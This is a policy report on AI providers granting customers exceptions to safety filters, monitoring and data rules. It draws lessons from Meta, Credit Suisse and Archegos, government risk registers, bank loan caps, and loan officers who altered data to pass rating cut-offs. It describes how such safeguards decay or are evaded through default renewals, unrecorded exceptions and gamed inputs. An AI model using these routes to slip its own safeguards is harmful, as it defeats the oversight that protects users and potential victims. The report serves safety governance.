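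Meta had shown the year before that it could do much more. In the second half of 2024 a special team cut the share of Chinese revenue that came from banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. The company then disbanded the team, after what one document called a "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Seven percentage points of 2024's Chinese revenue of $18.4 billion is about $1.3 billion a year. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. He said Zuckerberg had instead told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

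### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a New York firm that invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Several banks financed its bets on share prices. When it defaulted in March 2021, they lost about $10 billion in total, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate and published the findings as the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

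Many of the bets were swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos if a share rose and Archegos paid the bank if it fell. The bank held a deposit, called initial margin, to cover its losses if Archegos failed to pay. Customers prefer a low margin because it lets them place larger bets with the same money.

The concessions began in 2017, when too many of Archegos's bets pointed in the same direction, which triggered a demand for extra margin. Archegos asked to be excused, and the bank agreed on condition that the imbalance across all of Archegos's holdings stayed below 75%. Archegos went over that limit several times in the following years, and each time the bank gave it a grace period, once as long as five months.

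In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse for lower margins on its swaps and said that another bank required less. Credit Suisse cut the rate from an average of 20% to 7.5%, which reduced the deposit on $100 million of shares from $20 million to $7.5 million. The deposit also didn't increase if the shares rose, so if they doubled in value, it would cover a fall of only 3.75%.

Credit Suisse had reasons to think this was safe. Archegos was then betting on some shares to rise and others to fall, and these bets partly offset each other. In the bank's tests, Archegos's total margin was nearly three times the exposure in a severe crisis. The bank also kept the right to demand more margin if Archegos's holding in any share grew too large relative to daily trading. Archegos regularly passed that threshold, but the bank never used the right. The lawyers concluded that staff seemed never to have intended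 to use it, "for fear of alienating the client".

This right was the compensating control for the lower margin. An auditor who read only the contract would have found the control satisfactory.

The unit that set margins was part of the business that earned money from Archegos. When the unit's head died in February 2020, the bank gave the job to a managing director who had covered Archegos in sales and marketing for several years. The new head became the main contact for Archegos, and so had to make demands on a client they had spent years trying to please.

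A separate credit risk department set limits on how much the bank could lose. By the second half of 2020 Archegos had exceeded several of them, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), from the UK bank supervisor. One was the limit on potential exposure, which estimates the largest loss from a default while ignoring the most extreme 5% of outcomes. The others covered losses in simulated market crises. The breaches continued after a senior committee discussed Archegos in September. The bank mostly responded by raising the limits or asking for less than it needed:

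| Date | What Credit Suisse did |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Set a temporary limit of $900 million on losses in one simulated crisis, to last until the end of November |
| Later in 2020 | Extended the temporary limit to the end of December |
| December 2020 | Moved Archegos to a unit with a higher risk appetite, and gave up contract terms that might have protected that unit |
| January and February 2021 | Lowered Archegos's credit rating, but raised its potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million |
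| March 8, 2021 | Asked for $250 million more margin, or a move to margins that rise with risk, which would have required almost $1.5 billion at the start |
| Rest of March 2021 | Paid Archegos $2.4 billion that it owed under the swaps, without using its right to raise the margin at three days' notice |

The temporary limit was only $100 million below the one for top-rated clearing houses and governments. Senior managers approved it on the day they received the proposal. Analysts in London had noted some drawbacks, but nobody told the managers about them. Approval of the following month's extension took until the next morning.

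The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the bank had raised Archegos's margin only when Archegos agreed. It also said the bank should have realised by February 2021 that its terms were more generous than other banks'.

Fear of losing the client explains only some of the bank's mistakes. On March 12 the bank renewed more than $13 billion of swaps by accident, against an explicit instruction, which looks like disorganisation. Paul, Weiss found no fraud or ill intent, and criticised the competence of the staff and the resources they had. But incompetence alone would produce mistakes both for and against Archegos, and most of the known ones favoured it.

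Credit Suisse removed nine executives over Archegos, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. In July 2023 the UK supervisor fined the bank £87 million, after a discount for settling early. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) found that the bank had mismanaged the risk "despite repeated warnings". According to *Archegos* (2023) by FINMA, the Swiss regulator, the US fine was $268.5 million and FINMA had also opened proceedings against a former manager.

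### How revenue changes the decision

Part of a customer's power comes from the profit the provider would lose if the customer left. In the running example, giving the penetration testing firm an unfiltered model causes expected damage of $300,000 a year, of which the provider bears $30,000. Suppose a customer that brings in $200,000 in annual profit has a 5% chance of leaving if the provider refuses its request. Refusing then costs the provider an expected $10,000, which is less than the $30,000 it saves, so the provider refuses.

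A customer worth $4 million a year makes the same request. Refusing would now cost the provider an expected $200,000, so it agrees without anyone misjudging the risk or breaking a rule, even though the expected damage is still $300,000.

If the larger customer also brings twenty times the risk, the provider's share of the expected damage is $600,000, and the provider refuses again. Revenue distorts the decision when it grows faster than risk. A large company has more logins to steal but usually also has better security, so its risk may well grow more slowly than its bill. Some leniency towards large customers would then be justified, but a provider would have to show that the risk was lower, not just that the contract was bigger.

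Revenue is also easier to see than harm. Meta's staff could calculate the monthly revenue from the accounts they wanted to close, but the victims were scattered across many countries and mostly unknown to them. An AI provider's sales team can likewise state a contract's value to the dollar, while nobody knows who the victims of misuse would be.

Unlike Meta, which collected billions of dollars from rule-breaking advertisements, an AI provider earns a trivial amount if a thief uses a security firm's account to attack a hospital. The firm also wants to stop the thief as much as the provider does. The provider's conflict of interest is closer to Meta's when the customer itself wants the forbidden use, as the Pentagon might have under the contract it demanded.

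### Where AI providers are vulnerable

Important customers usually have somebody inside the company who speaks for them. Meta's business partners have dedicated contacts, and at Credit Suisse a former salesperson came to run the unit that set Archegos's margins. AI providers have account teams too, and some providers tell customers to send exception requests to those teams. A provider could at least bar employees from reviewing exceptions for a customer they used to sell to. This would be easy at a large company, but a small one might have few other people who understand the customer.

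Staff at Meta and Credit Suisse could make exceptions for important customers without declaring them above the rules. They could grant a grace period, a second review or a temporary limit, each of which sounds like a step towards enforcement. The default when the time runs out therefore matters a great deal. At Meta, a post that nobody reviewed came down if it was from an ordinary user but stayed up if it was from a listed user. An AI provider can choose the stricter default and turn a customer's filter back on at the end date unless a reviewer has renewed the exception.

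Delay does more damage in account enforcement than where a filter is still on. If the provider has promised to call a large customer before suspending its account, an attacker with stolen login details can keep using it until somebody answers.

A shortage of reviewers can make an AI provider safer or less safe, depending on which reviews are delayed. When Anthropic's reviews for its penetration testing tier ran late, applicants' filters stayed on. But if the late reviews are renewals, and exceptions continue until somebody ends them, safeguards stay off. A short queue doesn't prove that a provider is safe, because customers exempt from human review never enter it.

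The resale of protected accounts in China is a warning for providers whose customers build products on their models. Some products built on Claude may already pass Anthropic's temporary data exemption on to their own customers. The provider has then assessed only one of the many companies that benefit, and it may not know who the others are. Anthropic sensibly guards against this by requiring security firms to get separate approval before they use relaxed filters for clients.

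Customers can also threaten to switch to a competitor. Archegos pointed to a cheaper rival, and AI companies openly compete over how little customer data they keep. A customer's claim about a rival's terms may be true, but it is worth checking, since Credit Suisse ended up with looser terms than the rivals it was trying to match. A provider could ask to see the competing offer and any safeguards attached to it, such as the automated monitoring that OpenAI pairs with zero data retention.

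## What an exception register must record and how registers decay

Credit Suisse set an end date for its temporary limit on Archegos, then postponed that date when it arrived. An AI provider could easily do the same even if it records every exception. To prevent this, the register needs enough detail for someone new to judge each exception independently, and the safeguard has to resume when the exception expires.

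The best public evidence on such registers comes from government security teams, because auditors inspect their lists of known weaknesses and publish what they find. Most of these weaknesses are unintended flaws, such as outdated software, whereas an AI provider weakens its safeguards on purpose when it grants an exception, but the record-keeping is similar. Some governments also record deliberate departures. The Information Technology Executive Council's *Information Security Exception Policy* (2025), which applies in Kansas, sets out how to request and approve "deviations from established security policies, standards, or controls".

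### How security teams record an accepted risk

A US federal agency keeps its known security weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones, which gives each one a planned fix and a deadline. Cloud companies that sell to agencies keep such a plan too, under a government programme called FedRAMP. FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)* describes the process it is now replacing:

1. A scan or an outside assessor finds a weakness, and the company lists it with a severity rating.
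2. The company fixes it within 30 days if the risk is critical or high, 90 days if moderate and 180 days if low.
3. If a fix would stop the system from working, the company can ask to leave the weakness in place. If it wants a lower severity rating, it has to describe compensating controls that make an attack less likely or less harmful.
4. A senior official at the agency that uses the system approves or refuses the request.
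5. An approved weakness stays on the list of open risks, and the company reassesses it periodically.

The official also reviews the whole list every month, according to FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook*. For example, the software company GitLab sends its requests to the official with a monthly report, according to its *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure*.

An AI provider could usefully copy two of these rules. An approved weakness stays on the open list, so the total remains visible. FedRAMP also refuses all requests to leave a high-severity weakness in place, so the company has to reduce the risk before it can ask.

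The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, also limits how long exceptions last. Under its handbook, a written risk acceptance should state its duration, the weakness, how serious the weakness is, and why the agency cannot fix, transfer or avoid the risk. This guidance appears in the *2025 Audit of the CFPB’s Information Security Program* (2025) by the Federal Reserve's office of inspector general (OIG), an independent watchdog inside the US government that also audits the CFPB. The audit also cites NIST's risk management framework, under which an official should accept a risk only after a complete review of the system or of the controls it shares with others.

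Under the payment card industry's security standard, a business that handles card data cannot count a measure as a compensating control if the standard already requires it for the same item. An assessor also has to check each compensating control every year. If Anthropic applied the first rule when giving a penetration testing firm a further exemption, the firm could not offer its phishing-resistant logins in return, because Anthropic's programme already requires them.

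FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), which becomes mandatory on December 7, 2026, gives a company 192 days after evaluating a weakness to deal with it fully. If the company doesn't, or knows that it won't, it must list the weakness as accepted and explain why. FedRAMP had planned to require this from June 2027 but moved the date forward to match a new government directive on security updates (FedRAMP, 2026).

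The new rule makes it harder for a company to spend years describing a problem as nearly fixed. But once a weakness counts as accepted, the company no longer has to estimate when it will next reduce the risk. The eight items it must report don't include an end date or the name of whoever accepted the risk. FedRAMP also advises agencies that they generally need to review an accepted weakness again only if their own use or authorisation of the service changes.

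FedRAMP instead relies on disclosure. Companies must report to their agency customers at least once a month, and an agency that objects to a report can add its own protections or stop using the service. An AI provider that copied the 192-day rule without the disclosure would end up with a list of permanent exceptions.

### What auditors found in the registers

The CFPB did not follow its own handbook. The Federal Reserve OIG found 35 CFPB systems running in 2025 without a valid authorisation to operate, the formal approval that a federal system needs. Fourteen of the authorisations had expired. For the other 21 systems, the CFPB had used risk acceptance memos instead of the authorisation process, with no documented risk analysis in the memos.

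The CFPB objected that many of the systems were very low-risk and held none of its data. The auditors answered that more than half had a moderate rating and some contained sensitive information. One of the three CFPB systems they had picked for detailed testing also turned out to lack a valid authorisation, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Terminations of the 2025 Security Control Reviews for Three CFPB Systems* (2026).

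Staff losses explain only part of the problem. About two-thirds of the roughly 65 people working on the CFPB's information security at the start of 2025 were contractors, and in February the agency ended or stopped funding much of their work. But 19 of the 21 memos predate those cuts, so the CFPB was already accepting risks without a written analysis when it still had the staff to write one.

The CFPB also let its register of cybersecurity risks lapse. The inspector general recommended a register in 2021 and marked the recommendation as complete in 2023. The auditors found that by 2025 the agency was no longer maintaining the register. The CFPB called that finding misleading, but agreed to improve how it collects and ranks these risks.

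Other agencies have missed their deadlines too, and nothing stopped when the dates passed. The US tax agency, the IRS, had more than 500 late action plans, 23 of them for weaknesses rated critical or high, according to Nextgov's *IRS must speed up efforts to resolve IT security weaknesses* (2023). In an older audit, reported by Federal News Network, the Department of Homeland Security was running 136 programmes, some of them top secret, on expired authorisations.

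Temporary approvals can also outlast an emergency. During the pandemic, Nova Scotia's health authority let some technology projects go ahead on a signed Business Risk Acceptance Form before their security assessments were done. That may well have been sensible when hospitals needed new systems quickly, but the authority did not expect to finish assessing the projects still in use until October 2026, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Nova Scotia's *Cybersecurity Readiness in Healthcare* (2024).

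The Office of the Auditor General of Nova Scotia found that health officials could decide case by case which security standards to apply, and that they frequently accepted the risk. Three public bodies shared responsibility for the network, with little accountability. The one that ran the technology could raise concerns but had no authority to act on them. It tracked some of the risks, but nobody used that information to manage them. The office recommended ending all ad hoc risk acceptance. Its *2026 Follow Up of 2021 2022 and 2023 Recommendations* (2026) notes that the three bodies conceded in March 2026 that they had not yet fully carried out their plans to fix the technical weaknesses.

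A register can also list compensating controls that nobody independent has tested. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the people who assessed security controls often worked on the systems they were assessing. An independent group had the resources to cover only a small portion of the systems up for authorisation in a year, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The VA rejected all 19 of the audit's recommendations. It argued that NIST doesn't require an independent check of every control. The auditors accepted that the VA could concentrate on the riskiest controls, but they had seen no evidence that it did so.

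Some weaknesses are never recorded. The same VA audit found that staff had left some known deficiencies out of the action plans, and a separate inspection by VA OIG (2026) found overdue critical and high-severity weaknesses without the plans the VA required. The CFPB was running software its makers no longer supported, and auditors found no risk acceptance on file for it.

These gaps make the length of a list hard to interpret. According to FedScoop, the VA said it had cut the number of action plans more than a year old by 93%. It may have fixed the underlying problems, but an agency could produce the same figure by closing old entries in bulk or leaving new weaknesses off the list.

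Auditors look for failures, so their reports don't show how common these problems are. The reports also rarely link a neglected entry to an actual attack. But they show that a legal duty to keep a list, with yearly outside inspections, is not enough to keep it accurate. AI providers face weaker versions of both pressures for their exceptions, so their registers could easily be less accurate.

### What an AI register should contain

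The table shows a possible entry for the penetration testing firm in the running example, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer | The firm, with the number of the one account covered |
| Rule relaxed | The cyber filter allows code that exploits security flaws, but still blocks plainly malicious requests |
| Safeguards still in force | Usage policy, 30-day storage of prompts, monitoring, account enforcement |
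| Model version | One exact version, with no successors |
| Products and end users | Direct access for 40 named testers, with no resale |
| Reason | The filter blocked 60 authorised tests last quarter (three examples attached) |
| Estimated risk | Serious misuse has a yearly chance of 1 in 500 without compensating controls and 1 in 5,000 with them, and would do $150 million of damage; low confidence |
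| Compensating controls | Phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound traffic, background checks, each with the date and result of its last test |
| Outside services the controls rely on | The firm's login company |
| Sponsor | The account manager |
| Approver | A safety reviewer outside the sales department |
| Current owner | A safety analyst, with a deputy |
| Revenue at stake | $200,000 in profit a year |
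| End date | July 31, 2027, when the filter returns automatically |
| Triggers for early review | A new model version, a change of ownership, a failed control test, a break-in at the firm, a serious monitoring alert |

The reason recorded for an exception should be one that can stop being true. If the reason is that a filter blocks the customer's authorised tests, a reviewer can check at renewal whether it still does. A reason such as "strategic customer" gives the reviewer nothing to check.

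The number of end users can matter more than the number of customers. If the firm built its access into a tool and sold it to 300 clients, the register would still show one exception, but 301 companies would have the relaxed filter.

The register has a separate field for the login company because several customers may depend on the same one. If reviewers fill in this field from fixed choices, the provider can find every exception with the same weak point in seconds, instead of having somebody read every free-text entry. The Office of the Auditor General of Nova Scotia similarly recommended looking for patterns of risk across projects, because officials had judged each project separately.

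If the register names each exception's sponsor, an AI provider can see whether most of its exceptions come from one or two account managers. Some banks similarly track loan exceptions by loan officer, according to the OCC. Those account managers may just have unusual customers, but the provider should check whether that is the reason.

The current owner of an exception acts on its alerts and end date, and may not be the person who approved it. If a fifth of staff leave each year and each of 40 exceptions has a different owner, about eight will lose their owner within a year. The provider can deal with this with little effort by adding the transfer of exceptions to its procedure for departing staff.

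A reviewer who sees that a customer is worth $4 million may hesitate to refuse an exception, but if nobody records revenue, the provider can't tell whether large customers get easier approvals. The finance department could add the figure after the reviewer has decided.

The register would also be valuable to criminals, since it lists the accounts with the weakest safeguards. FedRAMP bars companies from revealing specific details that would probably help an attacker, and an AI provider should restrict access to the register for the same reason. But the provider shouldn't restrict it so tightly that the people responsible for safety can't use it, as happened with NASA's waiver records.

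### Why a new model version should reopen an exception

When a reviewer approves an exception, they judge the risk of a particular model without a particular safeguard. With its compensating controls, the exception in the example has an expected damage of $30,000 a year. Suppose the next version of the model is better at finding security flaws, making serious misuse twice as likely and twice as damaging. The expected damage rises to $120,000 a year, even though the customer, the contract and the filter setting have not changed.

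An exception can extend to new models without anyone deciding that it should. Customers often request a model by a general name that always points to the newest version. If the provider attaches the exception to the account instead of to an exact version, the customer gets each new model unfiltered on the day of its release.

A new version can also make an exception unnecessary. If its filter is better at recognising authorised tests, the firm may be able to work with the filter on.

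Providers release models often, and reviewing 40 exceptions from scratch each time would be a lot of work for little benefit when the changes are small. But providers already test new models for dangerous abilities, and one set of results can serve every exception of the same kind. If the new version is no better at attacking computer systems, a reviewer could extend all the filter exceptions in an afternoon. If it is much better, each exception needs a proper review.

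Meanwhile, the customer can keep using the old version without the filter and the new version with it. This causes the customer little trouble unless the provider is about to retire the old version, so the provider should start the reviews well before the retirement date.

### How to find unrecorded exceptions

Filters, monitoring and data storage are software settings, so a provider can compare its exception register with the settings in use. It needs a list of every account whose settings are looser than the published policy, taken directly from the systems that apply them, because a list kept by the sales team would probably miss the same exceptions as the register. Software can then match this list to the register by account, safeguard, model version and end date.

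Comparing only the totals can miss errors. Suppose 44 accounts have loosened settings and the register has 40 entries. The difference is only four, but there might be 37 matches, seven unrecorded exceptions and three entries for settings no longer in use. Even a match may hide a problem, such as an exception that covers more users than the reviewer approved.

TIGTA (2025), the inspector general for the US tax system, similarly compared a security scan of one IRS computer platform with the platform's inventory and found live equipment missing from the inventory. It also found servers that had neither the required protection nor a documented decision to go without it. The numbers are redacted in the published report.

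Governments struggle with this partly because they don't know everything they own. MeriTalk reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency had no documented procedure for checking that its list of systems was complete. Canada's government began working towards a full inventory of its devices in 2017 and expected to continue until at least 2027, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Gaps exist in the federal government’s approach to defending against cyber security* (2025). An AI provider has an easier task, because it must know about an account to bill it. Customers who buy a model through another company's cloud are harder to check, since that company may control some of the settings.

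The provider also needs to choose the right baseline. Comparing each account with the strictest published rule would list arrangements like Google's master agreement terms, which a comparison with the normal settings for that class of customer would miss.

A setting can also differ from what the software does. For example, a filter may be on but fail to screen requests from a newly launched product. The provider can check for this by sending harmless test requests that the filter should block.

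These checks miss promises made in contracts. If the provider has agreed to call a customer before suspending its account, no setting changes until a suspension is due. The legal department could compare each contract with the standard one and refuse to complete the signing until any looser safety term has a register entry. That should work for new contracts, but it would miss promises made by email or phone.

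Old contracts are more difficult because the provider can't change them alone. When the Office of the Auditor General of Nova Scotia recommended adding minimum security terms to existing contracts, the public bodies disagreed because their suppliers would have to consent. They planned to review the terms at renewal instead. An AI provider could have the same trouble if its register gives an exception an end date but the contract doesn't, because ending the exception on that date would breach the contract.

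Tolerated violations leave even fewer records to compare. The OCC counts a borrower's breach of a loan condition as an exception even if the bank has waived it, and an AI provider could apply the same rule to its customers. Staff would record an exception whenever they gave a lighter penalty than the standard one. The provider could then look for cases where its software recommended suspension and an employee chose a warning. This would catch lenient decisions, but not violations that nobody investigated.

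### Automatic expiry or renewal by default

Automatic expiry restores the safeguard on the end date unless a reviewer has renewed the exception, whereas renewal by default keeps the exception in force until somebody ends it. At many organisations, including the CFPB, the paperwork expires but the system keeps running, which in practice is renewal by default.

Government agencies have a good reason to tolerate expired paperwork. If the CFPB switched off a system that handles complaints, consumers would lose the service. When an AI customer's filter exemption expires, the customer can still use the model with its usual filter, so an AI provider can enforce expiry dates more strictly.

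The main objection to expiry is that it disrupts customers. A tester might be halfway through checking the hospital's login server when the filter comes back on, only because a reviewer was on holiday. The hospital may then wait longer to learn about a dangerous flaw.

But renewing exceptions by default also causes problems, and these are harder to notice because customers don't complain about keeping an exception they no longer need. A customer who loses one by mistake will complain the same day.

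Suppose 40 customers like the security firm each have a six-month exception, and every six months a tenth of the exceptions still needed stop being needed. If all 40 are renewed by default, about 14 will be unnecessary after two years. At $30,000 each, the expected damage from those 14 is $420,000 a year.

With automatic expiry, the provider has to consider about 80 renewals a year, which costs $24,000 if each takes three hours at $100 an hour. If it misses the deadline for one in twenty, four customers lose their exceptions by mistake. If each loses $24,000 worth of working time before the provider restores the exception, the total cost, including the reviews, is $120,000. Expiry is then much better, provided the reviews catch the exceptions that are no longer needed. If misuse were ten times less likely, the unneeded exceptions would cause only $42,000 of expected damage, and renewal by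 default would be cheaper. It therefore makes sense to use short terms for the most dangerous exceptions and longer ones for the rest.

The provider can also prevent most of the disruption. It could warn the customer and the account manager 60 days before the end date, and avoid end dates that fall in the middle of a known job. If the reviewer is late, the provider could allow one 14-day extension. The safety reviewer's deputy should grant it, not the sales team. A second extension should require a full review, because otherwise extensions could become another way to renew by default.

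Expiry is harder to apply to exceptions to data storage rules. If a hospital's exemption expired, the provider would start storing patient information that the hospital may have no right to share. The provider and the hospital need to agree in advance on an alternative, such as moving the hospital to an older model that the storage rule doesn't cover.

When exceptions expire often, reviewers may approve renewals in batches without reading them. To make this less likely, the provider could require the sponsor to submit new evidence each time, such as recent examples of blocked work and the latest test of each compensating control. If the sponsor sends nothing, the exception ends. Busy account managers will then let some exceptions lapse because renewing them isn't worth the effort, and those are probably the ones customers needed least.

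## How caps on exceptions work and how they are evaded

End dates remove exceptions that customers no longer need, but a provider can still accumulate too many needed ones. A cap on the total is meant to prevent this. Once the cap is reached, reviewers have to decide whether a new exception is worth more than an existing one, which they never do when they consider requests one at a time.

### The cap on high-ratio property loans

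The clearest existing cap applies to property loans at US banks. Guidelines from the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators set a maximum loan-to-value ratio (the loan amount divided by the property's value) for most types of property, such as 65% for raw land and 85% for a finished office building. Mortgages on owner-occupied homes have no maximum, but a loan for 90% or more of the home's value counts as an exception unless the bank has mortgage insurance or other suitable security.

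A bank may exceed these ratios for a borrower who is strong in other ways. It should put its reasons in writing, keep them in the loan file and report the total of such loans to its board at least quarterly. Together, these loans should not exceed 100% of the bank's total capital, the funds that absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Those on property other than one-to-four-family homes should not exceed 30%.

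A bank with $80 million of capital can therefore hold up to $80 million of these loans, with at most $24 million on offices, farms, apartment blocks and the like. If it already has $50 million on homes and $20 million on offices, it has room for another $10 million, but only $4 million of that can go to offices.

The whole loan counts towards the cap, not just the part above the maximum ratio. A $1.8 million loan on a $2 million office building is only $100,000 over the 85% maximum, but it uses $1.8 million of the $24 million cap.

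Going over the cap doesn't automatically stop a bank from lending. Under the Federal Reserve's 1999 *High Loan-to-Value Residential Real Estate Lending; Interagency Guidance*, a regulator that is concerned can tell the bank to reduce its high loan-to-value loans, raise more capital or submit a plan. Regulators also look more closely at a bank as it approaches the cap.

Changing what a cap is measured against can loosen or tighten it even if the percentage stays the same. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, faced this problem when some small banks no longer had to calculate total capital. Its *Real Estate Lending Standards* (2021) switched to tier 1 capital, the core part of a bank's capital, plus the allowance the bank sets aside for bad loans. A bank with $72 million of tier 1 capital and an $8 million allowance would still have a cap of $80 million.

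The FDIC compared the two measures before switching. Of the 3,215 banks it supervised, 3,063 had property loans totaling more than the old measure, so they could in theory exceed the cap. Under the new measure, 3,055 could. The FDIC also considered using tier 1 capital alone but rejected it because that would have tightened the cap.

The cap is a good model of how to write a limit, but it is much less clear whether it prevents losses. The FDIC lacked comprehensive data on loan-to-value ratios and could not say how many banks had loans above the maximum ratios, so the cap is not proof that limits work.

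Banks also set their own caps. The OCC notes in its 2026 guidance that banks commonly express exception limits as a percentage of the loan portfolio and of capital. They often set limits for all exceptions together, for each portfolio and for each type of exception. For example, a bank might cap the car loans it makes to people whose debts are too high for their income. Separate limits matter because a modest total can hide a large concentration in the riskiest type.

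### What could replace capital at an AI provider

Capital is a good basis for a bank's cap on exceptions. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank at its limit could lose every dollar of the loans it made as exceptions without losing more than its capital. It is also expensive to increase, so a bank can't easily make room for more exceptions.

An AI provider's number of customers has neither property. If a cap allowed exceptions for 4% of customers, a provider that grew from 1,000 to 2,000 customers could double its exceptions from 40 to 80, although nobody would be better protected against misuse. Total usage has the same weakness. If exempt customers send 30% of all requests and everyone else's usage then doubles, the exempt share falls to 18% even though no safeguard has been restored.

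Staff time for monitoring exempt customers is a better candidate. In the earlier example, analysts had 60 hours a week to spare and each exception needed three, so the provider could support 20 exceptions. It could raise that cap by hiring more analysts, much as a bank raises capital. It could also evade the cap by cutting each review to one hour, so the cap would need a fixed minimum review time per customer.

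The closest equivalent to capital would be money the provider sets aside, or insurance it buys, to compensate outsiders. If one incident could do $150 million of damage, $450 million of cover would support three high-severity exceptions. An insurer would then have its own reasons to examine the exceptions. But the damage estimate is little more than a guess, and money can't undo some kinds of harm.

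The most practical cap may be a fixed number, not a percentage. It would rise only if the board voted to raise it, not simply because of growth. A provider could add the limit on staff time, because promised monitoring is worthless if nobody has time to do it.

### Counting exceptions or weighing them

A cap also needs a unit. Suppose the hypothetical provider's 40 exceptions are 28 low-severity, nine medium-severity and three high-severity ones. If these score 1, 3 and 10 points respectively, the total is 28 + 27 + 30 = 85 points. Suppose also that the 40 customers send 30% of all requests.

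| Measure | Current total | Cap | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 40 exceptions | 50 | Within the cap | A few very dangerous exceptions |
| Share of usage | 30% of requests | 25% | Over the cap | A dangerous customer that sends few requests |
| Severity points | 85 points | 60 | Over the cap | Mistakes in the scores, and weaknesses that customers share |

A cap on points gives the provider a reason to close the most severe exceptions first. Closing the three high-severity exceptions would bring it under 60 points, to 55. It would have to close 25 of the 28 low-severity ones to get there instead. Under a cap on the count, closing a trivial exception helps as much as closing a dangerous one.

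The weights are a judgement, and they can determine whether the provider is within its cap. With weights of 1, 2 and 4 instead, the same exceptions score 58 points, which is within the cap. The provider should therefore choose the weights before it knows what total they will produce. The ratios between them should roughly reflect expected damage. In the running example, compensating controls cut expected damage from $300,000 a year to $30,000, so an exception without them should score about ten times as many points as the same exception with them.

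Three broad classes are less accurate in principle than a sum of expected damage, but they leave reviewers less room to understate the risk. Nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate expected damage, and a reviewer who wants to approve a request can always pick a lower one.

Low-severity exceptions should still score above zero. The OCC calls an exception critical if it weakens the bank's ability to protect its interest in a loan. But it warns that a consistent pattern of noncritical exceptions can also reveal a critical lack of control.

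Adding up the points for each exception understates the risk of a customer with several. Two medium exceptions would total six points, but a provider could score a relaxed filter combined with an exemption from monitoring as high severity, at 10 points. It could also limit how many exempt customers may rely on the same login company.

### Safeguards that should have no exceptions

For some safeguards, the right cap is zero. These include rules against uses that could do enormous or irreversible harm and that hardly any customer legitimately needs, such as designing a weapon to kill large numbers of people. If such misuse would do $10 billion of damage and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected damage would be $1 million a year, five times the yearly profit from the penetration testing firm. At 1 in 1,000 it would be $10 million, and no reviewer could tell those two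 probabilities apart.

The other, less obvious group consists of the controls that let a provider notice and reverse a bad decision about anything else. A provider should never let a customer negotiate away the power to suspend an account or withdraw an exception, the log of changes to safety settings, or the requirement to record exceptions in the register.

Some existing rules already apply even to customers who have exceptions. Anthropic bans extortion in every tier of its programme for security professionals, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material even for customers with zero data retention.

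Absolute rules have to be narrow. A vaccine laboratory may need to ask about dangerous viruses, so a rule that banned the whole subject would block useful work and tempt staff to make unrecorded exceptions. The provider could allow no exceptions for help with building a weapon and let verified researchers apply for access to the rest of the subject.

### When a cap becomes a quota

If a provider caps exceptions at 50 and has 40 open, sales managers may assume they can have ten more, and reviewers may find it harder to refuse a weak request because there is still room under the cap. The provider could then have more exceptions than it would have had without a cap.

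The bank guidelines reduce this danger by requiring a written justification for every loan, even when the total is well below the cap. An AI provider can require the same for every exception, and can avoid dividing the cap among sales teams, who would each want to use their share. It could also lower the cap when exceptions close and nobody has a good case for replacing them. These measures are sensible, but there is little direct evidence that they work.

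Reaching the cap creates different problems. The provider that grants six exceptions a quarter and closes 5% of those open would reach a cap of 50 late in its third year. After that it could approve only two or three a quarter, the number it closes. Account managers would then have a reason to give up exceptions their customers don't need. But if the places go to whoever complains loudest, large customers will probably get most of them. A reviewer should instead compare the safety and usefulness of the competing requests without seeing how much revenue each customer brings in.

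A cap can also limit the wrong thing. Meta limited how much revenue its enforcement team could cost the company, which restricted the safeguard rather than the harm.

The more a cap interferes with sales, the stronger the temptation to get round it. Staff can do so without breaking it openly.

### Changing the inputs

If staff can't get an exception to a limit, they may change the information that decides whether the limit applies. The best evidence comes from the European bank mentioned earlier that lent on hard information alone. Berg and colleagues examined 242,011 consumer loan applications made there between May 2008 and June 2010.

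The bank's software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the applicant's details and ask for a new rating. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their fixed salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether borrowers repaid.

In one case, an applicant for a €4,000 loan had €23,000 of debts and got a rating of 12, one notch too low. The officer lowered the recorded debts to €10,000 and raised the monthly income by €50, which produced a passing rating of 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

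On January 1, 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' targets unchanged, so the researchers could check whether the extra attempts followed the cut-off. The table shows how many times, on average, officers requested a rating for applications that started at the cut-off or one notch below it. The last two columns show what share of the loans finally accepted at the cut-off defaulted within a year.

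| Period | Cut-off | Attempts, starting at the cut-off | Attempts, starting one notch below | Defaults after one or two attempts | Defaults after more than two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2008 | 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| January 2009 to June 2010 | 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

When the bank moved the cut-off, the jump in attempts moved with it. This is hard to explain by honest corrections, because officers fixing typing errors would have no reason to make more corrections just below the cut-off. Extra attempts predicted significantly more defaults only at the cut-off, where changing the details could turn a rejection into a loan. Loans also defaulted more often when officers had reduced the applicant's recorded debts and costs, which they could do by leaving something out, whereas inventing income would have required a document.

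*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, also concludes that manipulation was widespread. That doesn't mean every officer cheated, and some repeated attempts were surely genuine corrections.

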